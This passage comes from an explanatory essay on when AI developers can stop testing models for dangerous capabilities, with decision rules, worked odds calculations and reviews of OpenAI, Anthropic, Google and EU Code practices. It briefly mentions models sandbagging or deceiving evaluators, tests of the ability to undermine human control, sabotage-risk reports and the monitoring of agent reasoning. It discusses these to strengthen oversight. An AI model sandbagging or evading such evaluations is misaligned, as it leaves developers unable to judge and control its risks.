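- act as if the hazard were present, by applying the safeguards without proof that the model needs them.

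A developer can combine these choices by applying safeguards straight away and continuing to test whether it can remove them. METR suggests that a developer whose model reaches a worrying score should often pause and build better evaluations before paying for expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. The developer then loses time while it works to reduce the uncertainty.

### Weighing the two mistakes

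Suppose for now that the team can't test any further and has to choose between stopping and taking precautions. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present, given everything the team has seen. If the team stops and the hazard is present, the loss is M, the cost of a missed hazard. If it takes precautions and the hazard is absent, the loss is N, the cost of needless precaution. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

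p × M < (1 − p) × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives

p / (1 − p) < N / M

The left side is the odds that the hazard is present. The right side is 1/L, where L is the harm from missing a hazard divided by the harm from needless precaution (M/N). The team should therefore consider stopping only when the odds fall below 1/L. If missing the hazard would be 50 times as bad as guarding against it needlessly, the odds have to be below 1 to 50.

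M is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus their cost. Suppose a hazard would do $3 billion of damage and the safeguards cost $20 million. If they would prevent all the damage, L is 149. If they would prevent only half, L is 74, because the other half happens whatever the team chooses.

The answer also depends on whose losses the team counts. A developer bears most of the losses from needless precaution, through lost sales and delays, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a missed hazard. A developer that counts only its own losses will get too low a value for L and stop too early. Planning to release the weights raises M, because a mistake would be hard to undo. It also raises N, because acting as if the hazard were present may mean not releasing the weights at all.

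### A worked decision

Suppose a team starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous ability, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). It runs three independent campaigns and finds nothing. As before, each campaign has an 80% chance of finding an ability that familiar methods can reveal, and never produces a false positive. The team multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of three clean campaigns. That ratio depends on the chance that only an untried method would reveal the ability.

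| | Untried methods: 10% chance | Untried methods: 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Likelihood ratio of three clean campaigns | 0.107 | 0.028 |
| Odds afterwards | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| L = 50 (odds must be below 0.02) | May stop | May stop |
| L = 300 (below 0.0033) | May not stop | May stop |
| L = 1,000 (below 0.001) | May not stop | May not stop |

More campaigns of the same kind would do little to change these answers. With a 10% chance that only an untried method would work, the odds can't fall below 0.011, so the team can't stop if L is above 90. With a 2% chance, the limit is 450. To stop at L = 1,000, the team would need to reduce that chance below 0.9% or have good reason for a lower starting probability.

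The permission to stop at L = 300 is also fragile. The odds are 0.0031 and the limit is 0.0033, so the decision would reverse if the starting probability were 11% instead of 10%, or if the detection rate per campaign were 75% instead of 80%. The permission at L = 50 is more robust. Even with a 10% chance that only an untried method would work, reversing it would take a starting probability of about 16%.

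The team should write down the starting probability, the detection rate, the allowance for untried methods and L before the first campaign. Nobody can measure most of these inputs precisely, so a team that chooses them after seeing the results can probably get whichever answer it wants. If reasonable values lead to different decisions, the team should use the more cautious ones or look for evidence to settle which are right.

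A team that objects to assigning a value to L, the loss from a catastrophe, can limit the probability of a catastrophe instead. METR gives the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, which may mean less than 0.1% for each of its next few increases in scale. In the worked decision, odds of 0.012 correspond to a 1.2% chance that the hazard is present. To stay under 0.1%, the team would have to show that an undetected hazard would lead to a catastrophe less than about 8% of the time.

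A limit on probability could let a developer skip a nearly free safeguard because the risk is already below the limit. The developer must also divide the limit among all its hazards, since ten separate risks of 0.1% add up to about 1%.

It's hard to tell what standard developers use now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Outsiders can still infer something from when a company stops testing. If it stops at odds of 0.012, it is acting as if a missed hazard would be less than about 84 times as bad as needless precaution, and outsiders can ask whether it believes that.

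### Whether another test is worth running

The 1/L rule only compares stopping with taking precautions. A team that could stop may still do better to run another test if the test is cheap enough. For this decision, the test is worth nothing unless at least one possible result would change what the team does. Its value is

expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after the result

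The team averages the second cost over all the results the test might give. It should run the test only if this value exceeds the cost of the test, including any delay and any risk of an accident.

Suppose needless precaution costs $20 million and the team has run three clean campaigns, with a 10% chance that only an untried method would reveal the ability. The team can now run a fourth campaign with either the familiar methods or a new one. The new method can reveal half of the abilities that the familiar methods can't, with the same 80% detection rate, but none of those that they can. The table shows the most the team should pay for each campaign.

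| Cost of a missed hazard | Best choice now | Familiar methods again | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (L = 50) | Stop | $0.6 million | $4.4 million |
| $2 billion (L = 100) | Take precautions | Nothing | $5.0 million |
| $6 billion (L = 300) | Take precautions | Nothing | Nothing |

At L = 50, either campaign could prevent a $1 billion mistake by showing that the hazard is present. The chance of this is 0.06% with the familiar methods and 0.44% with the new method. At L = 100, the team is already taking precautions, so only a clean result could change its decision. A clean result from the familiar methods would lower the odds from 0.0119 to 0.0113, still above the limit of 0.01. One from the new method would lower them to 0.0075, and the team could stop taking precautions.

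At L = 300, neither campaign could change the decision, so the team should take precautions without running either. It might still test for other reasons, such as finding out which safeguards the model needs most, but it shouldn't test merely to appear thorough.

Valuing tests one at a time can be misleading. Suppose L is 430 in the worked decision with a 2% chance for untried methods. A clean fourth campaign would lower the odds only to 0.0024, just above the limit of 0.0023, so it would be worth nothing on its own. A clean fifth would take the odds below the limit, so the team should value the two campaigns together.

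Teams can do much of this calculation before they start. Kaur defines a budget's "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can move the odds on that budget, and shows that rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise it. With starting odds of 0.111 and L = 1,000, the results must multiply the odds by 0.009 or less. If even a perfectly clean set of results couldn't do that, the team knows before testing that it can't rule out the hazard on that budget.

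A team may also have to choose which tests to develop for future models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* simulates a testing programme that grows over time and finds that such a programme should balance tests near the current estimated level of danger against tests for more severe dangers. Tests near the current level help evaluators track steady progress, and the more severe ones limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed.

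### Screening many hazards cheaply

Developers can't give every hazard a full assessment every time a model changes. They can use a cheap screen to decide which hazards need one, but the screen must miss very few real hazards, because nobody looks again at the ones it drops. If the screen misses a share s of real hazards and the full assessment misses a share f of those it examines, the share missed overall is

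s + (1 − s) × f

If the screen misses 20% of real hazards and the full assessment misses 2% of those that reach it, the developer misses 21.6% overall. Even a perfect full assessment would only reduce this to 20%.

False alarms matter much less than missed hazards. Suppose a developer screens 20 possible hazards, two of them real, and a full assessment costs $500,000. A cautious screen misses 1% of real hazards and flags half of the harmless ones for full assessment, so the developer pays for about 11 assessments. A more selective screen misses 20% of real hazards and flags 10% of the harmless ones, so the developer pays for between three and four. The selective screen saves about $3.8 million but misses 0.38 more real hazards on average. If each missed hazard would cost $1 billion, those extra misses add an expected loss of $380 million.

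The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a frequency threshold to decide which nearby accidents, such as explosions on passing trains, a nuclear power plant's design must allow for. Under Section 2.2.3 of its Standard Review Plan, which guides staff reviews, the design must allow for any type of accident that would cause a radiation dose above the legal guideline more often than about once in ten million years. If the data are too poor for an accurate estimate, an estimate of about once in a million years is acceptable, provided that reasonable arguments show the true frequency to be lower.

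Engineers calculate such a frequency by multiplying frequencies that they can estimate separately. Suppose 1,000 tank wagons pass a plant each year, one passage in ten million ends in an explosion, and one explosion in a thousand would cause a dose above the guideline. The combined frequency is then once in ten million years. By the rule of three, establishing that frequency from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years of plant operation without an accident.

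AI developers rarely have the data for this kind of calculation, so they screen with test scores. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes automated evaluations with "indicator" thresholds, scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Deeper studies, such as red-teaming by experts, then provide further evidence. Anyone can check a plant against the nuclear screen because it uses a published frequency of a defined harm. A test-score threshold is harder to check because its meaning depends on how well the developer elicited the model and how closely the test resembles the hazard.

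A developer can still make a test-based screen miss very little by using tasks clearly easier than the dangerous one. A model able to carry out a whole attack should manage its simpler parts, so the screen would flag it long before it became dangerous. The developer can also flag models at a low score. Weak elicitation is acceptable in a screen only if these choices leave a margin large enough to cover what better elicitation might add. For example, a screen based on AISI's 20-hour cyber range should count completed steps and refer any model that completes the first few for further testing, even if it doesn't finish the attack.

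### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI law by following its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter asks those companies to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These can be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Each company chooses what triggers them, such as a given amount of training computation or a change in who can use the model.

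A company can't drop a hazard after a clean result at a trigger point. It must still complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market, though it needn't repeat earlier work that remains appropriate. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This requirement limits the damage a bad screen can do before release.

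For the full evaluations, the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Companies have to minimise both the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues list the amount of computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting as things to adjust. At a minimum, the elicitation has to match:

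- what the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios could achieve; and
- how people will use the model, including the tools and scaffolds in products that the company plans or is considering.

Under the rule on expected use, a developer that planned to switch on a memory setting for every customer would have to include it in the evaluation. The rule on attackers is less demanding than Redwood Research's approach, in which the red team should outdo the attackers. A team that only matches an attacker has no margin if the attacker is luckier or works longer.

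The Code covers part of this gap by requiring a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods, which is close to the month that METR allowed for its example protocol. The Code also requires companies to give evaluators enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

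Companies must report how they elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. After a null result, all of these samples would be failures. If half the failures were spurious, as in METR's GPT-4o experiment, five samples would include at least one spurious failure about 97% of the time. If only 10% were spurious, the chance would be 41%. Five samples can therefore expose a badly run test, but they may miss a rare fault that hid the only successes. The EU's AI Office can ask for more samples.

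Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with these requirements. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in weapons-related tests, counting a result as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A reported practice shows that a company used a method, but not that it used the method enough to support a null result.

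The Code permits a lighter assessment when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to show three things for the risk in question:

1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error or minor increases that add no material risk.
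3. There are no known differences, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the company can skip evaluation by outside experts for that risk. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. Under the Code, the company is still expected to do its own evaluations.

The requirement about known differences matters because models with similar scores can still differ in what they can do. Showing that two models have similar true success rates also takes a lot of data. If each model succeeds on about half of 100 separate tasks, the new model's true success rate could still be about 12 percentage points higher than the reference model's. Reducing that uncertainty to two points would take about 3,400 tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempt the same ones. Samwald and colleagues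 require a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, so a company shouldn't treat equal scores on a small benchmark as proof that the models are equally capable.

A comparison is also only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. The company must know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Usually the model must also have gone through the Code's full assessment, but a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without it. A short period without known harm is weak evidence against a rare hazard, so companies should use a fully assessed reference model whenever they can.

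### Acting as if the hazard were present

The Code says that companies should use state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with less advanced ones. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, judges that tests can't yet conclusively rule out a given harmful capability, because a model's abilities are broad and depend on context, so people often discover unexpected ones after release.

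A team can still stop for hazards of moderate severity, where it can reach the low odds that the 1/L rule requires, as the worked decision shows at L = 50. For the most severe hazards, L may be in the thousands, and the small chance that an untried method would work is enough to prevent stopping. The judgement by Bengio and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to these hazards, and a team that can't wait for better tests has to take precautions.

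OpenAI made this choice in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for a person. It classified the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework and applied the corresponding safeguards. It did this even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its standard for High.

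In August 2026, the company faced a similar decision about cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them; or
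- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra's preliminary results were strong, not null, but they didn't show that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had to decide what to do before it knew whether Astra had. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring Astra's actions and written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements and arranged for government agencies and outside organisations to test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

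Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after further evaluations, the company concluded that Astra met the Critical standard. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

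One correct call doesn't show how often such precautions are unnecessary. Developers can learn that only by continuing to test after applying the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that stops testing once it classifies a model as dangerous may also miss that the model has reached an even higher level, for which the existing safeguards are too weak. Safeguards aren't fully reliable even at the level they were designed for. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the protections of 19 AI systems in public use.

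Precautionary classification also lets companies apply thresholds inconsistently. If a company can call a model High without showing that it meets the definition, outsiders can no longer tell what the label means. The company might use it for one model and not for another with similar results, perhaps because the second is more urgent to release. And if no company can rule out a severe hazard, every new model may get the same label, and there will be pressure to weaken the safeguards that come with it.

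Existing policies give some grounds for this worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. METR warned in 2024 that a developer that rewrites its evaluations after a model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to design new ones that produce the result it wants.

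Defenders of the practice can reply that precaution doesn't change the threshold. OpenAI kept the same definition of Critical throughout August and changed only what it would do while it was unsure whether Astra met it. If safeguards required proof of danger, a company could avoid them by running weak tests, which would rarely prove a model dangerous. Precaution removes that incentive. Samwald and colleagues give the precautionary principle an important role when the scientific data don't allow a complete assessment.

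This reply is convincing only if the company applies precaution consistently. The company should state in advance how much uncertainty requires the safeguards, for example whenever the odds are above 1/L. It should also publish its test results separately from the level of protection it has chosen. It can add safeguards quickly, but should remove them only on new evidence that outside experts have examined. These rules would leave it some freedom to exceed the precautions its evidence requires, but much less freedom to fall short of them.

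## Deciding what reopens a closed hazard

A team that says it has stopped testing for a hazard may have made any of four decisions. The table lists them in order of how much testing the team gives up.

| Decision | What the team gives up | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| End this round | More trials for now, while the hazard stays open | The planned trials ran properly, and another would cost more than it is worth |
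| Exempt this model | Tests and safeguards for one saved version, used in a stated way | Low enough odds of the hazard, at an elicitation level beyond that of the relevant attackers |
| Exempt later models judged similar | Full tests of the model's successors | The same evidence with room to spare, and a reliable way to notice when a successor is no longer similar |
| Remove the hazard from the programme | All routine tests for it, on any model | A reason that will still hold for much more capable models |

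A team that ends a round of testing too early loses little, as long as it keeps any safeguards in place. Exempting a model from further testing is riskier, partly because the model keeps changing. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team, Google tested a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro for the ability to undermine human control, then stated a conclusion that covered versions up to the middle of June. That may have been reasonable, but it already exempted later models judged similar.

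Such exemptions can end up covering models far ahead of the one tested if the team compares each model only with the one before it. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective computation of the last. (Effective computation combines the effects of more training computation and better algorithms.) No single step looks large, but the fifth successor has 7.6 times the effective computation of the model that the team tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) avoided this problem by comparing new models with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment.

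A null result can't justify removing a hazard from the programme, because it applies only to existing models. If each of the next ten models has a 2% chance of being the first with a dangerous ability, skipping the tests on one model carries a 2% risk of missing that ability, while skipping them on all ten carries an 18% risk. The chance per model will probably also rise as models improve.

It is often better to drop the full test and keep a simpler one for an ability that models would develop first. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out dangerous levels of automated AI research by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Full tests would begin once a model could do those tasks.

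### Events that should reopen a case

Six kinds of event should make a team reconsider an exemption.

| Event | How the team can detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Automated tests of every new version, compared with the last fully tested one | Full assessment of the new model |
| A new elicitation method | A named person follows research and tries promising methods on harmless tasks | Rerun the failed tasks with the new method |
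| New tools or access | A check before each product launch | Retest with the new feature switched on |
| Release of the weights | The developer's own release plan, or security monitoring in case of theft | Before a planned release, test with fine-tuning; after a theft, assume attackers can fine-tune |
| A real incident | Misuse monitoring, and reports from victims or other developers | Restore safeguards while investigating |
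| A success by outside testers | A channel that leads to the people who closed the case | Reproduce it within days |

One reproduced success should be enough to reopen a hazard, but closing it again should require the whole process. Ignoring a real success could do far more harm than running an unnecessary round of tests.

Important new elicitation methods are the hardest of these events to detect, because people publish new methods constantly and most make little difference. A team can't rerun every dangerous-capability test each time. It could keep a set of harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, all of which the exempt model failed. If the model passes several of these harmless tasks with a new method, the dangerous-capability test is worth repeating.

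Outside testers may test a different version from the one the developer releases. Google gave several outside groups access to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for some weeks, but they didn't test the version it released. Google's experts then judged whether any findings crossed a danger level, so a dangerous capability found by an outside group would at least have reached people who could act on it. Many companies lack a clear process for acting on such findings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 10 of 12 companies scored 10% or less for having a clear path from the discovery of a new risk to a change in their wider risk management.

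Teams should also reopen a case when the test that closed it stops being informative. By 2025, two of Google's three older sets of hacking challenges had become too easy for its models and the third was still too hard, so none could show much difference between model generations. A team relying on those scores might have missed a more capable model.

### Why retesting depends on holding the weights

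While a developer holds the weights, each test only has to stay valid until the next one, and the developer can restrict the model if a later test goes badly. Evaluators can also keep up with new methods because, as Redwood Research points out, they can read the same published research as attackers.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds a way to make an exempt model dangerous, and that people use the model for five years. If the developer retests every six months and always catches the method at the next test, the model stays dangerous for an average of three months after a discovery. Because discoveries are unlikely, the expected exposure over the five years is only about three weeks. If the weights are public, the developer can't end the exposure, and the expected total is about seven months. Retesting every month would shorten the exposure for a model on the developer's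 own servers, but not for public copies.

Tests of a public model can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next release, but they can't undo a mistaken exemption. Theft creates the same problem without warning. In 2025, Anthropic said that its assessments included a safety margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, but that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

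### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, so outsiders can follow how its rules for retesting developed.

| Version | When Anthropic reassesses |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After a fourfold increase in effective computation, or every three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a fourfold increase, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation |
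| 3.4 (July 2026) | In a report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" |

The first version also asked for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and the dangerous level. A model could therefore grow fourfold before its next test, as the retesting rule allowed, and still be short of that level.

Anthropic couldn't measure the buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that the evaluations in one domain weren't designed to measure the buffer, and that it relied on observations and rough predictions instead. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. One round finished three days late because the evaluators were improving their elicitation.

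Anthropic responded by doubling the interval from three months to six, on the grounds that the shorter one had led teams to test often instead of testing well. But a longer interval gives new elicitation methods more time to spread before anyone tries them on the model. Anthropic could have kept a quick check every three months alongside the deeper assessment.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment. If a model had reached neither trigger, Anthropic required "no further testing", though the official responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment. If the model had reached a trigger, evaluators had to show that it was unlikely to become dangerous without surprising advances in widely accessible methods. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next expected round of testing, which gave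 an estimate of how long a null result would last.

Using both triggers made sense, because either could come first. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective computation grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months

so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled, as in the same example, effective computation would grow 81-fold in a year. A fourfold increase would then take 3.8 months, and a team that followed only the calendar would test too late.

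By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Although nobody had shown that the model could do this work, Anthropic no longer wanted to rely on its judgement alone, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

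Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under the July 2026 version, it reports every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For internal models, it publishes this analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

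The new rules are better in one respect, because the regular reports also cover older models still in use. Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to use risky internal models between reports still seem reasonable. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic should have published a separate analysis. The fourfold rule was crude and relied on an uncertain measure, but it gave people a number to check.

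All these triggers work best when abilities grow gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. If that happened, a model could gain a dangerous ability while still appearing similar to its predecessor.

### Google's extra tests of Gemini 2.5

Google sets alert thresholds well below its critical capability levels, the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google expects no model to reach the critical level before the next regular test. If a model passes the alert threshold, the usual interval between tests may be too long.

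Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google had run its full set of evaluations because the model was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. On a new benchmark of key hacking skills, it solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, which Google set at the level of an experienced security professional. The model would reach the critical level if it could help attackers cut the cost of a serious attack by at least 90%. Google judged that it hadn't reached that level but that a later version might within months.

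Google responded by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. No model reached the critical level in the additional tests. Google handled the near miss sensibly, since it didn't treat the hazard as absent or wait for the next scheduled round of testing.

The scores may have risen partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro had more attempts. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and on this benchmark it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge but earlier models only 10 to 30. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 50. This matters little for an early warning, because the extra attempts make a false alarm more likely than a missed hazard. But a team comparing models to decide whether they are "similar" should give each the same number of attempts.

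Google was less careful about another hazard, the possibility that Gemini 2.5 Pro could greatly speed up AI development. It had no dedicated test for this, but concluded that it was unlikely because the model hadn't reached the alert threshold for fully automating AI research. Yet in its discussion of cyberattacks, Google pointed out that a model that can't automate an attack may still help a human attacker. The same reasoning applies to AI research, so Google needed a dedicated test before it could close this hazard.

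### From 16 steps to a finished attack

AISI's results on The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, show how quickly a null result can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10.

The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The change from no completed attacks to several is more important, and it came about two months after the release of Opus 4.6. A team that retested only every six months would not have found it until the summer.

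An average of 16 steps should already have worried anyone hoping to close the hazard. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would complete each step about 95% of the time and finish the whole attack in about 22% of its runs. Some of the later steps were evidently harder than that for Opus 4.6. Even so, evaluators had little reason to think its successor would fail too. They could have justified ending the round or, with enough attempts, exempting Opus 4.6 against a weak attacker, but they shouldn't have exempted the next model.

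### Persuasion as a dropped hazard

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the hazards it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Its tests had found considerable persuasive ability, so this was not a case of dropping a hazard after a null result. Four months earlier, it had rated o1 "Medium" for persuasion, on a scale from Low to Critical.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria. The revised framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

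Other developers reached different conclusions. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. In September of that year, Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, out of concern that people could misuse models to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice covers.

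In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion because models were bad at it, these results would have shown that it needed to reopen the hazard.

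But the study doesn't refute the reason OpenAI gave. A model can be extremely good at persuading people to donate without being able to cause thousands of deaths or otherwise meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To show that the decision was wrong by OpenAI's own standard, critics would need evidence that persuasion on this scale could plausibly lead to such harm. They could also argue that the definition is too narrow, since it may leave out serious damage to elections that is hard to count in deaths or dollars.

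The study still gives OpenAI good reason to revisit the decision. How much harm persuasion can do depends partly on how persuasive models are, and OpenAI made its judgement when models were weaker. A hazard that a developer drops because the harm seems limited needs a review date as much as one it closes after a null result.

OpenAI's alternative measures are to limit political campaigning and investigate misuse, but it can't enforce those limits or investigate when people run its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on their own computers rather than through its services. Its worst-case study of that model covered only biology and hacking, not persuasion. If the case for dropping persuasion depends on controlling how people use a model, a plan to release the weights should reopen persuasion as a hazard.

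### The record to keep

A team that closes a hazard should record enough for someone else to reopen it. It should first write down which of the four decisions it made, because a later reader might mistake the end of a round for a permanent exemption. The next table shows an invented entry for a model that evaluators tested for its ability to attack industrial systems.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
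| Decision | Exempt this saved version only |
| Level tested | 59 attempts, refusals removed, 100 million tokens each, command line and summaries of long histories, no fine-tuning |
| Bound obtained | Success rate below 5% per attempt at 95% confidence, at this level |
| Assumptions | Criminal groups can't fine-tune the model; it wasn't sandbagging; a 2% chance that only an untried method would work |
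| Owner | A named person who can pay for a retest and restore safeguards |
| Expiry date | Six months after the test |
| Triggers | A method that solves related tasks the model failed, a new product feature, a plan to release the weights or evidence of theft, an incident, or one reproduced outside success |

The team should also keep the tasks, software and transcripts. Without them, it can't rerun the same test with a new method and may not be able to tell whether a later success came from the model or from a change in the test.

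For an exemption that covers later models, the team can estimate the expiry date from its safety margin. If effective computation grows by a factor of G each year and the remaining margin is a factor of m, the exemption lasts for

12 × ln m / ln G months

With ninefold annual growth, a tenfold margin lasts just over a year. But part of the margin may have to cover better elicitation. If the team reserves a factor of five for that, only a factor of two is left for new models, and the exemption should expire in less than four months. Because the growth rate is uncertain, the team should set the expiry date somewhat earlier than the one calculated from the formula.

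The owner needs enough authority to act without first persuading the people who want to launch the product. Few companies make this clear. Of the 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Microsoft explicitly named senior executives as owners of risks, and nine scored 25% or less on this point.

The owner should log every change to the record and the reason for it, especially a later expiry date or a dropped trigger. Without this log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened commitment. If the expiry date passes and nobody has renewed the exemption based on new evidence, the team should treat the hazard as open again.
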